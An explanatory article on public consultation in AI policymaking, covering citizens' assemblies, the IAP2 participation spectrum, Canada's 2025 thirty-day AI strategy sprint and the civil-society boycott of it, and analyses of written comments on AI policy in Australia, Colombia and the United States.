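# Public consultation in national AI policy: open meetings, citizen deliberation and the search for consensus

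## What public consultation on AI policy is and what it is for

In a public consultation on AI policy, a government asks people outside it for their views on rules, strategies or spending plans for artificial intelligence. A ministry might publish a draft AI law and invite written answers, hold a livestreamed town hall, or pay a hundred residents to spend several weekends discussing one question. In each case the public body still makes the decision.

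Deliberation is discussion in which participants learn about a question, hear opposing reasons and may change their minds before reaching a judgment. It concerns how people form their views, whereas consultation concerns who makes the decision. Residents who study AI in hospitals and then advise the health minister are doing both. A web form is consultation without deliberation. A trial jury deliberates but is not being consulted, because it makes the decision itself.

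A 2021 guide to evaluating deliberative processes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes deliberation from four other kinds of discussion. In debate, speakers try to win. In bargaining, each side trades concessions. Dialogue aims at mutual understanding and needs no decision. "Opinion giving", common at town halls and on online platforms, lets people state a view without first learning anything or listening to anyone. It is easy to mistake for deliberation because people take turns speaking in both.

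### Polls, lobbying, advisory boards and referendums

An opinion poll also collects the public's views, and its random sample makes it more representative than any open invitation. But respondents answer on the spot from what they already know, and no one is obliged to reply to them. The OECD's *Guidelines for Citizen Participation Processes* (2022) list polls among the tools of consultation. This does not fit well with the same guidelines' definition of consultation as a two-way relationship in which the government supplies relevant information beforehand and reports back on the outcome. A poll on its own includes neither step, though its results can be used in a consultation.

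In lobbying, a company or campaign group, rather than the government, picks the subject and approaches officials, often in private. The company may also send the same arguments to a public consultation, where rivals and critics can read them if the government publishes the responses. Members of an expert advisory board are chosen for what they know or whom they represent, and the OECD expects more specialised input from such bodies than from ordinary residents. In a referendum, voters make the decision, but they can usually only accept or reject wording that someone else has set.

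### The main forms

Five of the forms of consultation that governments have used are most relevant to AI. For the two that select participants at random, the table uses average sizes and lengths from an OECD collection of 289 cases, as reported by Česnulaitytė in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020).

| Form | Who takes part | How organisers find them | How long it takes | What it produces |
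|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for comment | Anyone who writes in: companies, charities, academics, individuals | Self-selection | Usually some weeks, up to a published deadline | Written answers, from one-line opinions to detailed redrafting |
| Open meeting | Anyone who attends or watches, sometimes with invited speakers | Mostly self-selection | Usually a few hours | Questions and broad first reactions |
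| Citizens' assembly | Residents, 90 on average | Lottery, usually with quotas | 18.8 days of meetings over 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | Residents, 226 on average | Random sample | 1.6 days | Survey results from before and after discussion |
| Opinion mapping | Anyone with the link, or an invited group | Often self-selection | Days or weeks, a few minutes per person | Groups of like-minded participants and the statements they share |

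Self-selection, in which people decide for themselves whether to take part, skews the views a government collects. Written calls tend to favour organisations with staff to answer them, and open meetings attract people who already care about the subject. Organisers can try to correct for this through selection by lottery, in which they invite people at random and then usually apply quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and region so that the final group resembles the population.

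Unlike an ordinary poll, a deliberative poll measures how people's opinions change after they learn about an issue and discuss it. James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford University in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample, brief the participants, let them question experts and talk in small moderated groups, and then survey them again. Participants cannot rewrite the questions or draft their own proposals, so the method suits a government that already knows its options and wants to learn how people would judge them after some thought.

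In opinion mapping, participants use software to read short statements, such as "AI companies should report serious accidents within a week", and mark whether they agree, disagree or want to pass. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies the statements that otherwise opposed groups support. Those statements are candidates for consensus, meaning agreement across opposed groups, but readers cannot tell how much agreement this requires unless the organisers state their threshold. Most of the citizens' assemblies in Česnulaitytė's data adopted recommendations by majority vote, whereas the Danish "consensus conference" marks the points on which every member agreed.

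The figures for citizens' assemblies need care because they rest on six assemblies, all in Canada and Ireland, most of which dealt with electoral systems and constitutional questions. Smaller groups, which practitioners call citizens' juries or panels, are far more common and average 34 members and about four days of meetings. Organisers use the names loosely, and the OECD reclassified five self-described assemblies as juries. Both fit the broad meaning of a citizens' assembly as a group of residents, chosen by lottery, who study a question, discuss it and agree recommendations. When a government announces an assembly on AI, the number of days is therefore more informative than the name. The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* set a minimum of four full days in person unless the organisers can justify less.

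Cost explains some of the choices between consultation methods. On the OECD's rough three-level scale, open meetings are low-cost, written consultations are low to medium, and deliberation among people chosen by lottery is medium to high. Such deliberation requires a venue, payment for participants and trained facilitators, who are neutral people who run the discussion and share out speaking time.

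### Five levels of influence and the promise at each

The form of a process doesn't show how much it will influence decisions, so practitioners describe that with the Spectrum of Public Participation, published by a professional body, the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2). IAP2 says it launched the Spectrum in 1998. The 2018 version has five levels, each with a promise to the public (IAP2, 2018). The AI examples here are only illustrations.

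- Inform: officials give people balanced information and promise to keep them informed. A ministry publishes a plain-language guide to its new AI law.
- Consult: officials ask for feedback on their analysis, options or decisions. They promise to listen, to acknowledge concerns and to report how the input influenced the decision. A regulator posts draft rules for comment and later publishes a government response, which sets out what it heard, what it accepted or rejected, and why.
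- Involve: officials work with the public throughout, and promise that people's concerns will show directly in the options they develop. Nurses and patients attend workshops before anyone has drafted the rules for AI in hospitals.
- Collaborate: the public becomes a partner at every stage, including the choice of the preferred solution. Officials promise to build its advice into the decision as far as they possibly can. Residents and civil servants write the options for an AI law together.
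- Empower: the public decides, and the promise is "We will implement what you decide." A government binds itself in advance to an assembly's verdict on police use of facial recognition.

Consultation in the broad sense covers the three middle levels, because the government takes the final decision in all of them. IAP2 uses "consult" only for the lowest of the three. This difference in usage causes disappointment, because participants may think that an official who promised to listen has promised to act.

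The same form of consultation can give citizens quite different levels of influence. Deliberative polls usually just inform a government about public opinion, but in 2017, as Česnulaitytė recounts, South Korea's government convened 471 citizens for three days with a mandate to decide whether construction of two nuclear reactors should resume. They recommended that it should, and the government complied.

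IAP2 does not treat the higher levels of its spectrum as inherently better. It considers different levels legitimate depending on the goals, the time available, the resources and how much people care about the decision. Organizing Engagement's *Spectrum of Public Participation*, an introduction for practitioners, also explains how the promise made at each level can be broken, which the official chart does not cover. Officials can inform the public selectively to mislead them. They can consult people with no intention of acting on the answers, or involve them only because a rule requires it. Partners in a collaboration may do most of the work while leaders take the credit. Empowerment can fail if officials hand a decision to people who lack the means to manage it.

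IAP2 is revising the spectrum. It ran a survey on proposed changes until 17 June (IAP2, 2026). According to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), a post by a consultant involved in the work, the final recommendations went to IAP2's international body in late July. They would drop "inform" as a level, on the grounds that one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision. They would also rename "consult" as "providing input", partly because "consult" carries legal weight in many countries. Most existing engagement plans still use the five-level version.

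### Why governments consult

Governments give three main reasons for consulting, and the OECD guidelines endorse all of them.

One purpose of public consultation is to gather information that officials lack. A ministry drafting rules on AI in hiring may not know which tools employers already use, what compliance would cost a small firm, or how a rejected applicant finds out that software played a part.

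Another purpose of consultation is to improve the policy itself, by exposing flaws in a draft or finding out which trade-offs people would accept. In one OECD example, São Paulo's city council asked users in 2018 what was wrong with its online services portal and let them test possible fixes. About 320 people took part, and the share of users who gave up on the portal fell by 30 per cent. This was a modest case and an easy one to test, since users could see at once whether a fix worked, whereas nobody can check so quickly whether a rule would prevent a rare AI disaster.

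The last reason for consultation is legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if the people it binds ought to accept it, including those who disagree with it. Perceived legitimacy is how far people actually accept the decision as fair, which surveys and experiments can measure. A skilful public relations campaign might raise perceived legitimacy without making the decision any more legitimate.

Legitimacy has three sources, which political scientists often label input, throughput and output. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people a decision affects, or a fair cross-section of them, could influence it. Throughput legitimacy depends on how fairly the process ran, which covers balanced briefings, equal speaking time, and openness about who paid and who set the agenda. Output legitimacy depends on how good the result is. A rule that experts write behind closed doors may prevent a great deal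 of harm but lack input legitimacy, while a fair assembly may recommend something that does not work. People disagree about whether consultation makes AI policy legitimate, and much of the disagreement is about how much weight each source deserves.

Different purposes also call for different designs. An official who wants technical facts should go to the people who have them, even if those people don't represent the public. The OECD suggests ordinary consultation for gathering expertise, and a representative deliberative process for contentious issues on which a government needs broad agreement and legitimacy. A single call for comment intended to serve all three purposes will probably serve the first best.

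### What the public wants, and why AI safety is a hard case

Polling in 2026 shows that Americans want AI policy, though a poll is a limited guide to what that policy should be. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on 2,140 US adults whom the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed in late September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent too slowly. Asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job, which helps to explain why a government might seek legitimacy beyond elections. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports from the same poll that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

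If those figures are right, at least three in ten must have rated both goals that highly. The published results do not show which goal these people would give up if the two conflicted, or whether "human control" meant licences for developers, outside testing of models or a halt to some research. A ministry has to settle these questions, and deliberation gives people time to weigh them.

AI safety policy covers rules and programmes to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the most capable ones. It is harder to consult the public on than most subjects because very few people have seen how a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, whereas a resident who comments on a cycle path knows the street. The OECD cites research showing that citizens can handle complex questions when organisers give them time and resources to learn, so the technical content is a reason to allow more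 time for consultation more than to leave the public out.

However, longer processes have trouble keeping up with the technology. The average assembly in Česnulaitytė's data took 47 weeks from first meeting to last, long enough for newer models to replace those members studied at the start. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

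Those companies also hold many of the key facts, such as the results of internal tests and what their unreleased models can do. An organiser who wants to brief citizens properly must therefore get some of the evidence from the firms the policy would bind.

A model built in one country can injure people in another, who usually have no vote there and no chance to comment in its consultations. A government's own public may also want slower AI development while other countries press ahead. President Trump has resisted slowing development on the ground that China would gain an advantage, and consulting only Americans cannot establish what China would do.

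## Setting the question, the promise and the timetable

Before a government consults the public on AI, its officials decide which choices are still open, how to word the questions, who else will advise, how long people have to respond and what will happen to the answers. These decisions limit what a consultation can change, and officials usually make them in private.

It helps a great deal if officials publish a list of what they have and haven't settled. Suppose a ministry has agreed to fund a national AI data centre. It can honestly ask where the building should go, which researchers should use it and how much water it may draw. If it asks whether the country should invest in AI infrastructure at all, people who write "no" will reasonably feel cheated when construction starts. The narrower questions give people more influence, because their answers can still change the plans.

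Promises need the same precision. "Your views will inform our strategy" commits officials to almost nothing, because they could read a submission, discard it and still say it had informed them. Even the modest "consult" level of IAP2's spectrum commits officials to reporting how the input influenced the decision. A promise that outsiders could check would name the decision, the minister responsible and the date, and would commit the government to giving reasons if it rejects a widely supported proposal.

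### How long to give people

The case for a short consultation is that delay can also do harm, because a spending plan that arrives late may suit a market that no longer exists. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026), by a law professor, compares the reports of experts who advised Canada's government in 2025 with the official summary. According to Geist, the experts went further and treated speed as strategic, arguing that countries that move faster lead, while those that hesitate end up regulating what others have built.

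The main reason for a longer consultation is that some people and groups would struggle to meet a short deadline. A charity may have one policy officer, who must read the documents, consult its members and get the board's approval. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, a review of that process, the law professor Scassa writes that short timelines are hardest for civil society organisations, small businesses and individuals with full workloads at work or at home. More time also helps people who know AI only through, say, a scheduling app at work, and who need to find out how a national policy relates to it.

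Shortening a consultation speeds up policy only if the consultation was causing the delay. Otherwise, the public has less time to respond and the policy is finished no sooner, which is roughly what happened in Canada.

### Canada's thirty-day sprint

On 26 September 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, announced a "national sprint" to prepare a new AI strategy. It would run from 1 to 31 October and combine an online survey open to anyone with an appointed AI Strategy Task Force, whose members would consult their own networks and report in November. According to The Logic (2025), a business news outlet, Solomon promised the finished strategy by the end of the year.

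In its launch release, the Government of Canada (2025) justified the pace by calling the moment "a turning point in history", with new technical capabilities emerging alongside geopolitical shifts. Solomon wanted a strategy that would build AI infrastructure faster, increase adoption across the economy and help make that economy the strongest in the G7. These are reasons for wanting a strategy soon, but the government did not explain in the release why the public should get thirty days rather than sixty, and it promised only that feedback "will inform" the result.

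The government divided both the task force and the survey into the same eight themes.

| Theme | Task force members | Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | 4 | 4 |
| Adoption by industry and government | 3 | 3 |
| Commercialisation | 3 | 3 |
| Scaling Canadian companies and attracting investment | 4 | 4 |
| Safe AI systems and public trust | 4 | 3 |
| Education and skills | 4 | 3 |
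| Infrastructure | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 26 |

Adoption, commercialisation and scaling together had ten members and ten questions, compared with four members and three questions for safety and trust. Going by the job titles in the release, twelve of the 28 members were business executives or investors, and two more ran a technology trade group and a start-up programme. Other members included a researcher from a public-sector union, the head of the First Nations Technology Council and the co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Nobody came from a civil liberties or human rights organisation. The task force had no Black members at first. Scassa recounts that the government hurriedly added a Black law student after a large group of Black academics wrote to protest.

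The department in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), received about 64,600 answers from more than 11,300 respondents. ISED calls this its largest public consultation ever in its official summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). On average, each respondent answered fewer than six of the 26 questions. Eighty-three per cent wrote as individuals. Only 3,132 gave a location, and 7.6 per cent of those named Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live. ISED also received 32 reports from task force members and close to 300 other papers, and it used several AI models to help sort the material.

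Solomon postponed the strategy to 2026, citing the need to absorb the submissions, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, a technology news report. The task force's reports came out only in early February. Scassa points out that the experts got more time but the public did not. The strategy appeared on 4 June 2026, seven months after the survey closed.

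### How the wording steers the answers

Under the adoption theme, ISED asked, "How will we know if Canada is meaningfully engaging with and adopting AI?" and requested the best measures of success. The wording assumes that more adoption is success and leaves respondents to suggest ways of counting it. A nurse who thinks her hospital's new AI triage tool is missing sick patients has no obvious place to say so, and a simple count of adopters would treat her hospital as a success.

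A neutral version might read: "Which effects of AI, good or bad, should the government measure? What results should lead it to encourage a use of AI, restrict it or leave it alone?" Both the nurse and a manager whose triage tool works can answer these questions. A fair test of neutrality is whether an enthusiast and an opponent can both reply without first disputing the question. "How can Canada stop companies from forcing harmful AI on communities?" fails this test as badly as ISED's version, with the opposite bias. A government that has already decided to promote adoption can still ask how to do it, provided it tells people that the decision is closed.

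None of the 26 questions asks whether Canada should adopt AI more slowly or forbid particular uses, but respondents could write what they liked, and many rejected the premise. ISED's own summary reports deep scepticism, warnings of an AI bubble and widespread concern about "premature deployment". Some respondents raised safety under other headings. The Canadian Bar Association's *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy* proposed AI safety in response to a question about where Canadian research could lead the world, which came with prompts about breakthroughs and "first-mover advantage".

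So the wording did not silence critics, but its effect on the analysis may have mattered more. ISED classified answers by question and theme, and it had no theme for objections to the whole enterprise. In the summary, these objections appear mostly as qualifications, after a paragraph on how to carry out what the respondents opposed.

### The boycott and the People's Consultation

The best-organised opposition came in an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025). A copy dated 6 November lists 41 organisations and 123 individuals as signatories, including Amnesty International's Canadian sections and many law professors. They asked the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite the survey, which they said used "leading language" and put business interests first. Until then,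 they would not take part in what they called an attempt to claim public legitimacy for "an outcome already decided from behind closed doors". Scassa had made a similar complaint in October, when she told The Canadian Press that the task force leaned towards industry voices and the adoption of AI (*Experts say Ottawa’s new AI task force is skewed towards industry*, 2025).

Their request for time looks stronger in hindsight. ISED took about three months to process the October answers. If it had closed the survey on 2 February and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in early May, a month before the strategy came out. Nobody could have known that in October, when Solomon still planned to publish by the end of the year. But the government could have reopened the survey once he dropped that plan.

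The complaint about exclusion needs some qualification, because ISED told a parliamentary committee that it was also consulting provinces, national Indigenous organisations, and groups working on privacy, human rights, disability and inclusion. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), its briefing notes for the hearing, gives a deadline for these consultations in the first half of November, so these groups had little more time than everyone else. Four youth forums outside the sprint also drew up recommendations for the strategy.

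Boycotting also had drawbacks, because it made the pool of answers less representative and the minister could still cite its size. OpenMedia, an internet advocacy group, compromised by refusing to answer what it called "biased questions" but submitting findings from a survey of its own community.

The coalition behind the letter opened a rival process, the People's Consultation on AI, on 21 January 2026. In their launch statement, *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), published by the civil liberties coalition ICLMG, the organisers invited views on "whether–and how" Canada should adopt and govern AI. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* (2026) lists three levels of participation: basic submissions, advanced submissions from people with expertise in AI or another relevant field, and small community gatherings.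 The organisers supplied background reading, optional questions for different levels of knowledge, and a guide for running local discussions.

The organisers first set a deadline of 15 March, then extended it to 23 March, which gave people two months in all. On 30 March they sent the results to the prime minister and two other ministers and asked for an acknowledgement. In the covering email, they explained that these views had been missing from the sprint partly out of protest and partly because groups had lacked the capacity to respond. Marita (2026), a participant in one of the local discussions, forwarded the email to a mailing list. The organisers also published every submission online.

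Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports 65 submissions, and Marita puts the number from local discussions at twelve. Several submissions raised job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted compulsory equity and human rights assessments of public-sector AI, while the AI Ethical Futures Lab suggested taxing corporations that benefit from adopting AI. Other submissions cited a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company behind ChatGPT had deactivated the attacker's account over violent activity but had not alerted the police.

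Sixty-five is small beside 11,300, even though one submission may represent a whole organisation or a room full of people. The rival process allowed twice as much time and used friendlier materials, so time and wording were evidently not the only things that kept people away. It lacked the government's reach and could not promise that anyone with power would read the results. It was also self-selected and critical from the outset, so it is useful for finding objections that the official survey missed but a poor guide to what Canadians in general think.

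### What the strategy said, and who advises now

In his foreword to the Government of Canada's June strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy: AI for All* (2026), Solomon calls it "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". He cites the 11,000 submissions, the task force and meetings with Indigenous, labour, environmental and arts groups, but does not mention the boycott or the People's Consultation.

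In the strategy, the government argues that adoption will bring AI's benefits to Canadians and that adoption depends on trust. It aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, the kind of measure ISED invited when it asked about success. On safety, it promises a certification scheme for trustworthy products, new privacy and online safety laws, and $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but it does not propose a general AI law. Artists and writers had asked for opt-in consent and fair payment when AI companies use their work. The government offers them a $50 million programme to support creators in using AI "on their own terms".

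The government also says that Canadians of every background should have a "meaningful voice" in public debates about AI. That principle came under strain within four months, when Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026 to advise on how the strategy should develop. ISED says the new body will give independent, practical advice on speeding up adoption, fostering national champions, building infrastructure, making AI safer and protecting democracy. The council joins two older bodies, a general advisory council and a group on AI safety. The task force had already finished its work.

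Campaigners objected to the membership that same month. In an open letter, AI by All's *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, they welcomed the council but said its announced members came largely from government, academia, finance, technology, AI research and consulting. They found no clearly designated seat for civil society, Indigenous peoples, labour, disabled people or youth. They want permanent representation for these groups, with Indigenous participation designed separately on a nation-to-nation basis. In 2025 a coalition of social-sector leaders had already asked for a civil society council beside the task force, as Future of Good's *Canada’s AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council* reported.

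The council's remit includes ensuring that all Canadians prosper from AI, and an investor has no special expertise in what counts as a fair share. The government could reply that it picks such advisers for their knowledge, which would be a good answer if the council dealt only with technical matters. Giving affected groups seats would let them object while advice was still in draft, which a survey held before or after cannot do. It would not make the council representative, since one charity director cannot represent millions of people.

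### Signs that the decision was already taken

Outsiders can learn a lot from dated public documents, starting with ministers' statements from before the consultation. Solomon had said by then that he would not revive in full the AI law that failed in the previous parliament, The Logic reported. He was entitled to rule that out, but ISED then asked the public what regulations Canada needed without mentioning his decision in its questions.

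ISED asked how much computing capacity under Canadian control ("sovereign" capacity) the country would need. By 3 December, while officials were still reviewing the answers, the government had proposed $925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, most of which it had set aside earlier. In August it had also signed an agreement with Cohere, a Toronto company, to explore government uses of AI. Cohere's chief AI officer then joined the task force's group on safety and trust. Respondents who opposed public spending on AI infrastructure were therefore too late to influence that decision, but those with views on who should use the infrastructure may not have been.

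The gap between the closing date and the planned decision also suggests how much officials expect the answers to change the draft. Solomon originally allowed two months to read everything, write the strategy and get it approved, which is realistic only if few answers lead to changes. To the government's credit, it took longer when thousands of answers arrived.

Another warning sign is a summary that reports agreement without numbers. BetaKit noted that ISED attributes views to "respondents" without giving counts, and that the findings echo much of what Solomon and Carney had already advocated. The public may have agreed with them, so the resemblance proves little by itself. The disappearance of known disagreements matters more. Geist found that the experts were split over regulation, with some wanting to move quickly and others fearing that broad rules would hurt Canadian firms, but the official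 summary presented trust as a settled goal. He relied on AI-generated summaries, but Jaxson Khan, a former ISED adviser who looked through some of the reports, also found that the experts agreed on the problems and differed on the solutions. Scassa noticed that the conclusion reduced respondents' calls for "meaningful regulation" to certification, audits and AI literacy, which she called a "rather convenient consensus". ISED did keep one tougher idea in the conclusion, strict liability laws, under security.

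The most direct check is to compare the first announcement with the final policy. Solomon's aims in September 2025 were infrastructure, adoption and economic growth, and all three are central to the strategy he published in June. The open letter's signatories were therefore largely right that the direction was fixed in advance, but this does not show that every detail was. ISED has published the raw answers and the task force's reports, so anyone who believes the sprint made a difference can look in the strategy for a measure that respondents asked for and ministers had not already favoured.

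## Written calls for comment and who answers them

Canada's online survey was one form of call for comment. Australia, Colombia and the United States have also asked for comments on AI policy, and researchers have studied who responded and what officials did with the responses.

### How a call for comment works

Officials begin with a notice that gives the subject, the deadline and the people they want to hear from. In the United States they publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. On 6 February 2025 officials used such a notice to ask "all interested parties" what should go into a national AI Action Plan (Federal Register, 2025). The plan was meant to enhance "America's AI dominance" and spare companies unnecessary burdens. Opponents of those aims could still comment, but the notice gave them little reason to expect to influence the plan.

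The notice comes with background material, which may be a draft policy, a discussion paper or just a list of questions. After the deadline, officials publish the submissions, usually without confidential material, so that outsiders can compare them with the official summary. They then sort the submissions by issue, check the facts and decide what to change.

How far a government body must respond to comments depends on what it is writing. Before a US agency issues a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires it to consider the comments it receives. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten years of federal comments, explains that courts also expect the agency to address the significant ones. The White House had no such duty for the AI Action Plan, because the plan was an advisory document and the notice was only a "request for information".

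### Three consultations compared

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares written consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. In 2023 Australia's industry department invited comment on a broad discussion paper on responsible AI. In 2024 Colombia's science ministry invited comment on its draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically and sustainably, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did so on AI models with open weights, whose internal parameters anyone can download and alter.

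The researchers asked the same five questions in each country: how and when the government approached the public, what materials it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section of people, who took part, and whether it showed that it had used their answers.

Australia received 510 submissions and published 447. The US received 326 and Colombia 73. Each total was well under 0.01% of the country's population. The table gives Aaronson and Moreno's counts, with percentages of the published submissions.

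| Respondents | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 (36%) | 241 (74%) | 1 (1%) |
| Companies | 106 (24%) | 30 (9%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities, research bodies, think tanks | 66 (15%) | 25 (8%) | 42 (58%) |
| Non-profit organisations | 65 (15%) | 17 (5%) | 3 (4%) |
| Business and trade associations | 30 (7%) | 9 (3%) | no separate count |
| Government bodies and staff | 5 (1%) | 0 | 8 (11%) |
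| Other | 14 (3%) | 4 (1%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 447 | 326 | 73 |

The row for individuals is hard to compare between Colombia and the United States. Colombia's form asked people which sector they worked in, so a professor writing for herself would probably count as academia there and as an individual in the United States. Still, about 80 per cent of the Colombian respondents claimed expertise in education, research and innovation, so the ministry evidently heard mostly from specialists.

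Colombia's process was also the most rushed. The draft roadmap came out two days before the call opened, and the call lasted from 29 January to 6 February. The ministry didn't attach the draft to its announcement, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. NTIA gave people five weeks, but it asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. It publicised the call mainly through the official notice and speeches to Washington think tanks. Australia allowed about nine weeks, supplied further reading and held a virtual town hall and several roundtables. During those weeks, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used an algorithm to reclaim welfare payments. The scandal may have prompted some submissions, so Australia's higher response doesn't prove that its methods worked better.

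Evidence that officials used the comments varies widely between countries. The head of NTIA said the agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say which, and Aaronson and Moreno found nothing in its report to show how comments had shaped it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the call closed. The ministry told the researchers by email that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and attributed no changes to the public. Australia published an interim response in January 2024 that matched concerns to planned actions and answered particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. The government set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards and promised to explore a permanent one, which many respondents had wanted.

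Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless conclude that none of the three governments was "responsive", because none really changed its policies after reading the comments. This seems too harsh on Australia, given their own account of the expert group. Responsiveness is also hard to judge from outside, because a civil servant may drop a bad clause after reading a submission without recording why. Apart from the Colombian email, the researchers relied on published documents and speeches. Three cases are too few to show how governments in general behave, and the researchers chose these countries partly because they publish comments, so less open governments might do worse.

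Their summary makes eight recommendations to governments:

- Support AI literacy, with background materials that non-experts can follow.
- Keep channels for public comment open and monitor them consistently.
- Advertise calls widely, through social and traditional media and people the public trusts.
- Hold regular online town halls on AI.
- Try other methods, such as policy hackathons and public challenges.
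- Make sure that underrepresented groups take part, including people without reliable internet access.
- Respond to what people say.
- Do more to ensure that citizens have an opportunity to comment.

The last overlaps with several others, and the paper's detailed list omits it. Most of the eight would increase the number or variety of people who comment. Hearing from a wider variety of people helps because they bring experiences that officials would otherwise miss, but simply having more commenters helps much less than one might expect.

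### Why more responses do not make a call representative

Suppose a country has ten million adults, of whom 60 per cent favour strict rules on AI and 40 per cent oppose them. One supporter in 10,000 answers a call for comment, which gives 600 responses. Opponents feel more strongly, perhaps because they would bear the costs, and three in 10,000 of them answer, sending 1,200. Only a third of the 1,800 responses favour strict rules, although 60 per cent of adults do.

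If a publicity campaign makes everyone ten times as likely to respond, the government gets 18,000 responses and the share in favour is still a third. In general, let *p* be the share of the population in favour and *k* the number of times likelier opponents are to respond. The share of responses in favour is then

*p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

The total number of responses doesn't appear in the formula. If *p* is 0.6, the two sides look evenly matched when opponents are only one and a half times as likely to respond as supporters. A random sample of 1,000 people, if they all answered, would usually come within about three percentage points of the true figure.

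Officials could correct the result if they knew *k*, but to estimate it they would need a representative survey of opinion, which would itself answer their question. Weighting the responses by age or region doesn't solve the problem either, because opponents may be more likely than supporters to write within each age group and region.

Participation rates are therefore a poor test of a consultation. If one per cent of Australians had responded, the government would have received more than a quarter of a million submissions but still not known what the other 99 per cent thought. Journalists can also mistake respondents for the public when they report the results. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* had a headline saying that "just 3% of the public" agreed with the government's preferred copyright plan, but the figure was the share of consultation respondents who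 agreed.

### The US AI Action Plan

The request for information on the AI Action Plan drew 10,068 responses in just over five weeks. When the White House (2025) published them in April, it said the "huge volume" reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to analyse the submissions. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counted 9,313 from individuals, about 93 per cent of the total. Around 95 per cent of these concerned AI and copyright, and many discussed the effects on artists. About 40 per cent were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. IFP also extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisations' submissions. Of these, 1,129 concerned infrastructure and 605 concerned evidence of AI's risks, including calls for standard safety tests, incident reporting and funding for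 the government's AI Safety Institute.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort the same responses into 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". They discarded the other 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Their civil society group is mostly private individuals but also includes universities, trade associations and companies outside technology, such as PepsiCo. They found that technology companies generally wanted light regulation, while advocacy groups and academics put more weight on trust, accountability and protection from harm. The main exception among the companies was Anthropic, which called for mandatory tests of whether AI models have capabilities that threaten national security.

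The two analyses disagree sharply about how many individuals told the government anything useful. IFP called over 90 per cent of individual submissions, more than 8,000 comments, "non-substantive", whereas Carvão and colleagues discarded fewer than 500 in all. A two-line objection to companies training AI on an artist's work without permission expresses a clear opinion about policy but contains no policy detail. An analyst's threshold for substance therefore largely determines whether individuals appear in the results.

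The respondents selected themselves, and nearly all the individuals among them wrote about one issue, so the responses can't be the "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI" that Carvão and colleagues describe.

The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. *AI in every home*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with comments from 755 organisations. Many had asked for AI education and training, more energy and data centre capacity, and cooperation between government and industry, and the plan included all three. The White House added some priorities that few organisations had raised, such as opposing "woke AI" and limiting federal funds for states whose AI laws it considers obstructive. It left out common requests for copyright guidance, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.

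*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the plan with those in the comments and found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns. As in Canada, this overlap by itself is weak evidence of influence, because President Trump had ordered a plan to remove "barriers to American leadership" in AI before anyone commented. The omission of copyright is stronger evidence. Almost 9,000 people had written about it, and although Trump argued in his launch speech that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation, the plan itself did not address the issue.

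### Form letters and machine-written comments

Campaign groups can multiply responses by giving supporters a template, which thousands of people send in with few or no changes. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its internet rules, many of them from such campaigns.

AI consultations attract these campaigns too. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments from 40 US federal calls related to AI. In one pair, an artist in the animation industry and the owner of a small animation business made the same complaint about OpenAI and Google in almost the same words. Both may be real and sincere, but the second letter added almost no information for officials. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier research in which mass comments had little measurable influence on final rules.

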